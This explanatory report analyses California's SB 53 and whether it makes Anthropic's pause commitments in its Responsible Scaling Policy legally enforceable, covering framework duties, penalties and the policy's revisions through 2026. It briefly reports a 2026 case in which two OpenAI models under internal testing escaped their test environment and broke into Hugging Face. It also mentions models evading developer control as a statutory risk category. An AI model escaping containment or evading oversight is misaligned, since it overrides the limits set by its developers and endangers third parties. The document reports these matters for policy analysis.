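# California's SB 53 and whether it makes Anthropic's pause conditions legally binding

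## What frontier AI frameworks and pause conditions are

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. The framework describes how a developer assesses and manages catastrophic risks from its models. The Attorney General can sue a developer that fails in either duty, and a court can impose civil penalties.

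Companies had been writing such documents for two years before the law required them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023 and promised in it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its precautions could handle. No statute required Anthropic to keep that promise. SB 53 may have changed this for Anthropic and its competitors, but how much depends on the exact wording of each document and on what a court can order when a company departs from it.

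### Which models count as frontier

A frontier model usually means one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Sixteen companies signed pledges about such models at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which reproduces the pledges, covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The models that meet this definition can change whenever someone releases a better one. That does little harm in a pledge, but in a statute it would leave companies unsure whether the law applied to them.

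According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law covers a model if its developer used more than 10^26 computational operations (a hundred trillion trillion) to train it, including any later training that adapts or modifies it. Companies that train such models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue are "large frontier developers" and must publish a framework. Computing power is a crude proxy for danger, but developers can calculate whether they have crossed the threshold.

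### Why developers began to write frameworks

In 2023, people who thought about AI catastrophe disagreed sharply about timing. Some wanted a moratorium on development, and others thought it far too early to worry. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed a policy both groups could support without settling who was right. A developer would write down in advance which abilities it could not yet handle safely, test its models for them, and stop adding capability if those abilities appeared before the protections were ready. People who expect dangerous models soon should expect such a policy to constrain developers soon, while those who don't should expect it to require little beyond the testing.

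There was also a practical argument that such promises help a company plan its work. A company that has promised strong security by the time a certain ability appears has to hire security staff well before then.

METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient to contain the risks. In October 2023, after readers complained, it edited the page to make clear that it was not offering these policies as a substitute for regulation. It hoped companies would try out tests and procedures that regulators could later adopt. SB 53 follows that sequence fairly closely, since companies wrote these policies voluntarily before the legislature required them.

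Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own frameworks and, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the frameworks clause by clause.

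### What a framework usually contains

A frontier AI framework is largely a collection of conditional promises, together with the processes for carrying them out. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives their general form: if a model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay its work if necessary to ensure they are.

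The "if" half is a capability threshold, which describes an ability that would make a model too dangerous to handle with ordinary precautions. The most common thresholds concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. One of OpenAI's, for example, covers a model that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks.

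Developers run evaluations to learn how close a model is to a threshold. The ideal evaluation would give untrained people an AI adviser and test whether they could build and release a weapon, but nobody can run it. Developers mostly use far easier tests, such as written questions on biology. A model that does badly on these would probably fail at the real task too, but doing well doesn't show that it would succeed. A high score therefore usually means that the company can no longer show the model is safe, not that the model has been shown to be dangerous. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all put stronger protections on new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help somebody make a biological weapon.

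The protections, called safeguards, come in two main kinds. Deployment safeguards limit what users can get from a model. Developers train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor for abuse. Security safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief can undo the refusal training. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include deployment safeguards, and eleven cover weight security.

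A framework also needs decision rules that set out who reviews the test results, who may approve a release, and what the company does if a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready. All twelve have some arrangement for oversight and a procedure for revising the framework later, so each company can rewrite its own commitments.

### The four parts of a pause condition

The decision rules usually call for more protection while work continues. A pause condition applies when that protection is not available. It is a written statement that a developer will stop or delay training or deployment if specified circumstances arise. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight.

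Suppose an invented company, Saltmarsh AI, publishes this sentence: "If one of our models scores above 60 percent on our weapons-planning test, and our chief scientist confirms the result, we will stop training any larger model until outside testers have tried for thirty days to steal the weights and failed." The sentence has four parts. The trigger is a score above 60 percent. The chief scientist decides whether the trigger has occurred. Saltmarsh must then stop training larger models, though it can keep selling the model it has. Training can resume once outside testers have spent thirty days trying and failing to steal the weights.

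Few real clauses are this tidy. These are some of the ones that METR collected in December 2025:

| Company | Trigger | What stops | What allows work to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A model reaches a critical capability threshold, and safeguards cannot adequately reduce the risk | Deployment | The company finds and installs adequate safeguards |
| Meta | A model reaches the critical risk threshold, and the company cannot mitigate the risk | Development | The company identifies adequate mitigations |
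| Microsoft | The company identifies a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate | Development and deployment | Mitigation practices catch up with the risk |
| Magic | Models pass a benchmark score before the company's tests for dangerous abilities are ready | Further development | The tests are ready |

Magic, a small developer of coding models, has a trigger that an outsider could check: 50 percent accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Microsoft's trigger depends on the word "sufficiently", and NVIDIA's framework mentions only mechanisms to pause development "when necessary". The more a trigger depends on words like these, the harder it is for anyone outside the company to prove that it has been met. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe that frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds used in aviation and nuclear power. One reason besides evasiveness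 is that a precise score on the wrong test would measure something that hardly matters.

The table has no column for who decides because the company decides in all four cases. OpenAI's framework is more specific than most. It gives the final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk, to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. This arrangement can cause problems even when the company acts in good faith. When a model crosses a threshold on a rough test, the sensible next step is often to build a better test before doing anything expensive. But METR (2024) pointed out that the developer then has ample opportunity to build a test that gives the result it wants, and is under intense pressure to do so. A company could keep refining its evaluations for months and never declare the trigger met, without breaking its commitments.

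Pause conditions differ in what they stop, and the main division is between deployment and development. Amazon's clause requires the company to withhold a dangerous model from customers but does not stop it from training the next one. G42, a developer based in Abu Dhabi, restricts deployment if it cannot protect a model against misuse and pauses further development if it cannot protect the weights from theft. Pausing development over weak security makes sense because an unreleased model can still be stolen. The Carnegie Endowment's example goes further than any of these clauses, since a developer without the safeguards would not even store the model.

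The terms for resuming work after a pause get the least attention, though they can determine how much the pause achieves. OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to development at its highest capability level "until we have specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". This could mean that the halt lasts until the safeguards exist, or only until OpenAI has written down what they would have to be. Other passages in the framework require safeguards during development at that level, which favors the stricter reading, but a lawyer could argue for either.

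METR's original proposal allowed an exception that could negate the rest of a pause commitment. A developer could continue past its own limits if it believed that competitors' models posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them. It would have to admit openly that its work was no longer safe. A court asked to enforce a pause would have to consider any such exception along with the commitment itself.

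### Promises, duties and remedies

A company can break a voluntary promise without breaking the law, though it may damage its reputation or lose staff or customers. A legal duty comes from a source such as a statute or a contract, and somebody can take the company to court for failing to perform it. The Seoul pledges were expressly voluntary, and the industry has a patchy record on voluntary promises. One study that Bengio and colleagues cite in their 2025 update found that companies had done best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights, a safeguard on which a pause in training often depends.

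A civil penalty is money that a court orders a violator to pay to the state, without a criminal conviction. It is meant to deter violations rather than compensate anyone, as the law firm Foley & Lardner notes in its account of a 2020 California ruling. An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, and a company that disobeys one is in contempt of court. California statutes sometimes provide for both. For example, Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1749.8.4*, which is unrelated to AI, lets the Attorney General recover up to $10,000 for each violation and obtain an injunction against the conduct.

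Two older bodies of California law come up repeatedly in disputes over AI. The first, the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye explained in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration, Inc. v. Superior Court* (2020) that the Attorney General and local prosecutors can use it to seek civil penalties, injunctions and the return of money. The penalties are small, at most $2,500 per violation. But a court may also enjoin someone who only "proposes to engage" in unfair competition (Justia, *2023 California Code*), so a prosecutor can act before any harm occurs.

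The other is public nuisance. Nuisances include anything injurious to health. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2025), a nuisance is public when it affects "an entire community or neighborhood, or any considerable number of persons". A court can order the responsible party to abate (end) it. According to Justia's *2009 California Civil Code* (2009), private persons can sue only if the nuisance injures them in some special way.

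### Three questions for every case

Three questions determine whether a particular promise to pause has legal force, and answering yes to one does not answer the others.

1. Is there a duty? Some law has to require the company to do what it promised, and that law has to cover this company, this model and this date. If Saltmarsh has only $300 million in annual revenue, SB 53 does not require it to have a framework at all.

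2. Has the company made the promise in a form that the duty reaches? A duty to comply with a published framework most plainly covers the sentences in that framework. If Saltmarsh's pause appears there, the Attorney General has a text to enforce. If the chief executive announced it in a speech, or the company put it in a separate policy, the argument is much harder. Wording matters here too, since "we will stop" commits Saltmarsh to something and "we would consider stopping" commits it to very little.

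3. Can anyone compel performance? Suppose that Saltmarsh is large enough for SB 53 to apply, that the pause is in its framework, and that it trains the larger model anyway. The Future of Privacy Forum puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. For a company just above the law's revenue line of $500 million, that is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. A court might count more than one violation, but Saltmarsh could still pay and finish the training run. To stop the run, somebody would need the right to ask for an injunction, and a judge would have to be willing to grant it.

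## SB 53's duty to comply with a published framework

Section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. Whether this duty makes a promise to pause legally binding depends largely on the words "comply with" and on the word "approaches" later in the same sentence. The framework must describe how the developer approaches certain topics, and it isn't obvious how a developer would comply with an approach.

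### Who must have a framework

A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to take past the computing threshold, so the law can apply before it has finished its first frontier model. The $500 million revenue threshold is based on gross revenue in the previous calendar year, including the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control. Saltmarsh AI, the invented company with $300 million in revenue, would need a framework if a large technology company bought a controlling stake in it.

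Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report with each new model, report serious incidents to the state, and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty section applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that breaks these rules faces no penalty under it.

Business groups objected to the bill's revenue threshold while it was pending. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as proof that small developers can build powerful models. The objection has some force, since a model's danger depends on its capabilities rather than its developer's revenue. It makes no difference to Anthropic, which told the legislature that the bill would govern developers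 like itself.

SB 53 also does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If such a contract required a company to deliver a new model by a fixed date, the company could argue that California cannot penalize it for failing to pause.

### The ten topics

A framework consists of "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

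- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage, and information that people could easily find elsewhere does not count as a risk.

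These limits could matter for some pause conditions. Several companies have thresholds for automating AI research, which is not on the list. The Attorney General would probably argue that automated research makes a developer more likely to lose control of a model. A company could reply that its research clause was voluntary and outside the protocols that the statute covers.

The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics:

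1. using national, international and industry standards
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing models against them
3. applying mitigations based on the test results
4. reviewing the results and the mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company
5. using outside assessors
6. updating the framework
7. protecting unreleased model weights
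8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes
10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including models that get around oversight

Nothing on the list requires a pause. The fourth topic comes closest, but Saltmarsh could satisfy it by writing that its chief executive reads the test results before each release and then decides. The statute sets no capability level at which a company must stop and no maximum acceptable risk. None of the listed topics covers the decision to begin or continue a training run, although the statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from development. According to the Assembly committee, developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage these risks. On that reading, a company could state that it uses no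 outside assessors and still have a valid framework.

Supporters of the bill wanted companies to design their own practices and disclose what they do. Anthropic's letter praised its use of "disclosure requirements rather than the prescriptive technical mandates" of an earlier bill. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, gives the main reason. AI changes so quickly that a legislature acting early may lock in bad rules, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious risks. This approach is meant to produce evidence in the meantime. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the report, helped lead the expert group whose recommendations shaped the law, and he has since joined Anthropic.

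The drawback is that each company decides how far to bind itself. A company that publishes two pages of generalities takes on much less legal risk than one that publishes a detailed pause condition. Companies' frameworks already differed widely before the law took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 percent.

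Anthropic argued that the law would improve incentives, because without it companies might cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. This is a good reason to expect companies to have a framework, but a weaker reason to expect them to preserve its content, because a company can make its framework vaguer and still meet the duty to publish one.

### Complying with a description

Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 penalizes violations of a company's own framework, "though what constitutes a violation remains legally unclear". It is unclear because the law requires a company to describe its approach and then penalizes failure to comply with that description.

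A company's lawyers could argue that the law is about disclosure. Its title contains the word "transparency", and the legislature declared its intent "to create more transparency". The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote that the bill "simply requires companies to be transparent about the approaches they are using" (letter reproduced in Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 53*, 2025). On this view, a company that has honestly described its general approach has done nearly everything the law requires.

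The act's wording makes it hard to argue that an honest description is enough. "Comply with" appears alongside "publish", and the penalty section lists failure to comply with a framework separately from failure to publish one. Judges generally try to give every word in a statute some effect, and "comply with" would have none if developers only had to describe their practices honestly. The definition of a framework also refers to protocols, which people follow. When a large developer releases a model, it must summarize the steps it took "to fulfill the requirements of the frontier AI framework", so the drafters evidently expected frameworks to contain requirements. The act also directs courts to construe it liberally in favor of its purposes.

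The people who argued over the bill mostly read it the same way. The Secure AI Project's letter also described a duty to "write, publish, and follow" safety protocols. Anthropic told legislators that companies would be "publicly accountable for the commitments made in their frameworks or face monetary penalties". That would make it awkward for Anthropic to argue later that a framework contains no commitments. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, accepts that the law holds developers to their own commitments but objects that the state has no systematic way to check.

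A court would therefore probably treat the duty to comply as real. How much it requires would depend on the particular sentence. Suppose that Saltmarsh has grown past the revenue line and that its framework contains one of these:

| Sentence in the framework | What would break it |
|---|---|
| "We will stop training larger models if a model scores above 60 percent on our weapons-planning test." | Training a larger model after such a score |
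| "We run our weapons-planning test before every release." | Releasing a model without running the test |
| "We consider a pause when our safeguards appear inadequate." | Never considering one |
| "We regard pausing as an important option." | Almost nothing |

A description of a practice can bind a company if some conduct would clearly contradict it. Saltmarsh's sentence about running the test before every release meets this condition, because a release without the test would contradict it. The promise to consider a pause is much weaker, because Saltmarsh could keep it by holding a short meeting and deciding to carry on. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used similarly weak phrases, such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", for major steps like a halt in development.

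Clauses that leave the decision to an executive raise a similar problem. If a framework requires a pause when the chief executive finds the safeguards inadequate, and the chief executive wrongly finds them adequate, the company has arguably still followed its framework. The Attorney General would have a better case if nobody had made a finding, or if emails showed that the chief executive believed the safeguards were inadequate.

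SB 53 gives no agency the power to settle these points by regulation. Ten months after the law took effect, Ziosi and colleagues still listed how much detail a framework needs among the choices California had to make. Until the state makes those choices, companies can rely only on the statute and their own lawyers' reading of it.

### Misleading statements about compliance

SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. In addition, large frontier developers may not mislead people about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks.

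The law exempts a statement that the developer "made in good faith" and that was "reasonable under the circumstances". The statement must meet both tests, so sincere belief is not enough without a sensible basis.

The exception covers statements, not conduct. Suppose Saltmarsh's chief scientist understandably misreads a score of 63 percent as 53. The company announces that it is following its framework and continues training a larger model. The mistake could excuse the announcement, but the statute has no equivalent excuse for the training. A court could still consider the mistake when setting the penalty, because the amount depends on how severe the violation was.

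This ban may be more useful than the duty to comply when a framework is vague. A large developer must publish a report with every new or substantially modified frontier model, summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the steps it took under its framework. Each report contains claims that somebody can compare with the company's internal records. The Assembly committee's analysis relates these reports to the tobacco industry's history of concealing what it knew about smoking and cancer.

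The ban also covers some promises that a company makes outside its framework, because it applies to any statement about managing catastrophic risk, including one in a speech or blog post. If Saltmarsh's chief executive told an audience that the company would pause at a certain point, after privately deciding that it never would, the statement could be materially misleading. The Attorney General would have to prove what the company intended when the chief executive spoke. If the company meant the promise but changed its mind a year later, the ban probably would not apply, because the statement was true when made.

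### The bargain behind the law

The legislature had tried something much stronger in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whether or not they had promised to hold it back. Developers would also have needed a way to shut a model down completely and would have had to hire independent auditors. The Attorney General could have sought court orders as well as money. The maximum penalty for a first offense would have been 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for later offenses.

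Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill singled out models for their size and cost without enough evidence that these were the dangerous ones. He then convened an expert group, which recommended a "trust but verify" approach in its June 2025 report.

Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, took up the recommendations. According to his press release of July 9, 2025, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he amended SB 53 to require disclosures from the largest AI companies. That version was stricter than the current law, and the Assembly committee lists the changes later made to address opponents' concerns. These changes raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, removed whistleblower protections for contractors and the independent audits that were to begin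 in 2030, added the good-faith exception for misleading statements, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The successive official summaries in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that the bill had called for a "safety and security protocol" describing a company's testing procedures "in specific detail". In one of the less noticed changes, the legislature replaced this protocol with a framework describing how the company "approaches" a list of topics. So the vagueness about compliance was part of the legislative compromise. A company could cite this history to show that legislators chose not to demand detail. The Attorney General could answer that the same legislators kept the words "comply with" and a penalty for failing to do so.

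*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened SB 53. The Assembly committee called the bill's enforcement provisions "much more lenient" than those of SB 1047, but several industry groups still opposed it or asked for changes. The Senate approved the final version 29 to 8 on September 13, 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and Newsom signed it on September 29. He said it "does a little, not enough".

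### The 2026 session

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that two models OpenAI was testing internally had escaped their test environment in July and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The incident did not trigger the law's disclosure rules. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident mainly by death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a break-in that hurts nobody will usually fall outside the definition. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation.

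The request came ten days before the legislative session ended, and the session does not appear to have changed SB 53's duty or its penalty. Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), which summarizes the bills Newsom signed on the final day, covers subjects such as workplace surveillance, medical decisions and gene synthesis, but describes no change to the rules on frontier frameworks. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), a law firm's review of the session, highlights two new laws on independent AI audits, AB 1405 and SB 813. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) shows that SB 813 adds a chapter to the Government Code and does not amend SB 53's sections.

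Newsom also acted without the legislature on September 18, when he ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Such regulations might eventually impose their own standards, but they would need authority from a source other than SB 53, which doesn't let agencies add to the list of topics or define a violation.

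### What a violation costs

The penalty section, which Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025) also publishes, covers four failures by a large frontier developer:

- failing to publish or submit a required document that meets the law's terms
- making a prohibited misleading statement
- failing to report an incident
- failing to comply with its own framework

Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the Attorney General can sue to recover it. The section gives no power to order a company to stop, although the act preserves remedies that exist under other laws.

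A million dollars is not much for companies of this size. At the revenue line of $500 million a year, a company takes in about $1.37 million a day, so the maximum penalty equals about 17.5 hours of revenue. For any other company, dividing 8,760 (the number of hours in a year) by annual revenue in millions of dollars gives the equivalent in hours. The last column below assumes that a violation continues for 90 days and that a court imposes the maximum for each day:

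| Annual revenue | Revenue per day | Time to earn $1 million | 90 maximum penalties as a share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1.37 million | 17.5 hours | 18% |
| $5 billion | $13.7 million | 1 hour 45 minutes | 1.8% |
| $50 billion | $137 million | 10.5 minutes | 0.18% |

The cap is a fixed sum, so it deters a company less as the company grows. SB 1047's penalties would have grown with the cost of the model. For a training run with $1 billion of computing, the maximum for a first offense would have been $100 million. SB 53's original cap of $10 million was also fixed, but it would have equaled about a week's revenue for a company at the revenue threshold.

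The maximum penalty depends on how a court counts violations, and SB 53 does not define a violation. If Saltmarsh should have paused but instead trained a larger model for 90 days, its lawyers would argue that this was one decision and therefore one violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million. The Attorney General might argue that Saltmarsh committed a new violation each day, which would raise the maximum to $90 million. Legislatures sometimes specify that each day of a continuing violation counts separately, but SB 53 does not. The Attorney General could also count a violation for each clause Saltmarsh broke or each model involved. Any misleading statement about compliance would be an additional violation, since the penalty section lists it separately.

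Even if each day counted as a separate violation, the penalties might not stop a very large company. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum for 90 days would be $90 million, or less than 0.2% of that revenue. If the company expected a three-month lead over its competitors to be worth more than $90 million, it would have a financial reason to keep training and pay the penalties.

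Besides the fine, a judgment that an AI developer broke its own safety rules could put off customers, make regulators less willing to trust the company, and make hiring harder. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public criticism when it affects recruitment or their relations with regulators. Evidence that came out in court might also help people bringing other cases. For a company that sells itself on safety, as Anthropic does, these consequences could plausibly be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

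But a finding requires the Attorney General to choose to sue, and then to win or settle on terms that include an admission. In 2025 the state's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year for its work under SB 53, and said it could not do that work without new funding. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) grants that the penalty gives "some enforcement leverage" but argues that accountability also requires institutions able to investigate concerns and impose meaningful consequences. If the Attorney General settled for a payment without an admission, the company would pay a few hours' or minutes' worth of revenue, and no court would have decided whether it broke its promise.

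## Anthropic's pause conditions, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In the first four, from September 2023 to May 2025, it promised to stop if its safeguards fell behind its models. The fifth, version 3.0, took effect on February 24, 2026, dropping that promise and keeping a narrower one that depends on what Anthropic's competitors are doing. The latest, version 3.4, has been in force since July 8, 2026. A law that required Anthropic to follow the whole current policy would enforce only the narrower promise.

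### The promise to stop

The 2023 policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which were levels of capability and the protections each one required. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, says Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's original statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's scaling outran its ability to follow the safety procedures.

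The pause requirement was implicit: if every model at a given level must have certain protections, a company without them can comply only by not building the model. The pause had a fairly clear trigger and a clear end, since work could resume once the protections were ready. It would have stopped Anthropic from training more powerful models but not from selling the ones it had. Anthropic itself judged whether the trigger had occurred.

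Version 2.0, of October 2024, kept the promise but made its trigger depend less on fixed tests. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the first policy had specified some of the testing method in advance, including a sixfold safety buffer. Version 2.0 replaced this with an "affirmative case" that a model was still far enough from a dangerous threshold. It also extended the interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six. Anthropic made these changes because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance, and because the three-month schedule had led teams to test often instead of thoroughly.

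The first policy also automatically required stronger safeguards for any model that could replicate and adapt on its own. Anthropic later decided that this threshold was too low, and made the ability a "checkpoint" that called for more evaluation instead.

Anthropic made smaller changes in the same direction in the two 2025 versions. In March, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it had models that needed them. In May, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its ASL-3 security standard had to withstand. Neither change altered the pause commitment directly, but a company with an easier standard to meet is less likely to have to pause. The commitment was still prominent in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which opens by describing the RSP as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic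 harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

### Why Anthropic dropped it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The demanding safety standards are now in the second group, and Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

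The main reason it gives is a collective action problem. The old policy limited the risk from Anthropic's own models regardless of whether other developers did the same, but the danger to the public depends on all developers. If Anthropic stopped while less careful companies continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

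Anthropic had also found it "overly rigid" to list the controls that future models would need. It now prefers to ask what argument a developer should be able to make that its systems are safe.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, returned to the subject nine months later in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, that AI's benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

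The collective action argument is much stronger for a long pause than for a short one, because a company that stops for a year may never catch up, while one that stops for a few weeks probably will. The rewrite removed the obligation to pause in both cases. If every developer reasons this way, each can point to the others and none has to stop. Anthropic's answer is that outside bodies, probably backed by national regulation, should decide which developers must show that their systems are safe and whether they have done so. No such body existed when Anthropic gave up the promise, and SB 53, which had been in force for less than eight weeks, did not create one.

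### Whether the old promise was binding

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who wrote the Carnegie Endowment's paper on if-then commitments, defended the rewrite by arguing that the policy had always been revisable. His core goals for such policies had not included a substantial voluntary pause without regulation behind it. He had hoped the policies would become a floor for regulation if there was political will to reduce the risks, and thought they might be the best available option if there wasn't.

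Critics replied that Anthropic's staff had described the policy as binding. The company's publications give their claim some support. Anthropic called the policy a public commitment, and in 2023 it described the pause as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

These positions can be reconciled, because a promise can bind a company until the company changes it through its usual procedure. Under the current policy, the chief executive and a designated official propose changes, the board approves them, and Anthropic publishes the new text by the date it takes effect. Anthropic maintains that the situation that called for a pause had not arisen when it withdrew the promise in February 2026. If that is right, it withdrew the promise without having broken it.

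The critics therefore have a good point about how useful the promise was. A commitment to pause is useful mainly because it holds when pausing becomes expensive, and outsiders can't rely on it very much if the company can withdraw it as that point approaches. Old assurances from staff don't help much in law either, because SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk took effect in January 2026 and almost certainly doesn't cover what employees said in the years before.

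### The delay commitments that remain

PC Gamer reported that version 3.0 had replaced explicit references to pausing with softer language. That is right about the unilateral promise, but an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors" still commits Anthropic to delay its work in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning roughly models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. The table applies the four-part test to the old promise and to both surviving commitments:

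| | Promise of 2023 to 2025 | If Anthropic is in the lead | If competitors have strong safety measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Models outpace the safeguards they require | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or imminently will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or soon to have one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained |
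| Who decides | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| What stops | Training and deployment of models that lack the safeguards | AI development and deployment, "as needed" | AI development and deployment, "as needed" |
| What allows work to resume | The safeguards are in place | Anthropic has a strong argument that the risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead | Anthropic meets or exceeds its competitors' overall precautions |

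The appendix also covers the case where a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic promises a "significant effort" to match it, but does not promise to delay anything in the meantime.

Suppose Anthropic builds a highly capable model and cannot show that it is safe, while a competitor with weak safeguards is three months behind. Anthropic would not count as being in the lead, because another developer will soon have such a model. The other commitment would not apply either, because the competitor's safeguards are weak. Anthropic would therefore have no duty to delay, even though this may be the most dangerous of these situations. The gap follows from the reason for the rewrite, which was to avoid stopping while careless developers continue.

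This is probably also normal in the industry. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". The policy doesn't define "soon", but a few months would be a natural reading.

Under version 2.0, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that a model was far from a threshold, so uncertainty about the model favored stronger safeguards. The appendix instead requires clear or strong evidence about other companies, and no commitment applies if that evidence is poor. Anthropic mostly can't inspect those companies' unreleased models or security. It acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions are met and will have to use its judgment.

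A delay that begins because Anthropic is ahead may also end because competitors catch up while it waits. Anthropic can resume once it no longer believes it has a significant lead, even if it still has no good argument that the model is safe. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival that kept working at the same speed, the commitment would expire within about three months.

It is also unclear what Anthropic would have to delay. "AI development and deployment" could include training the next model, using the current one inside the company, and selling it to customers. The words "as needed" let Anthropic choose among these, as long as its choice leads to the required safety argument or to precautions as good as its competitors'.

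### Who judges the lead and the risk

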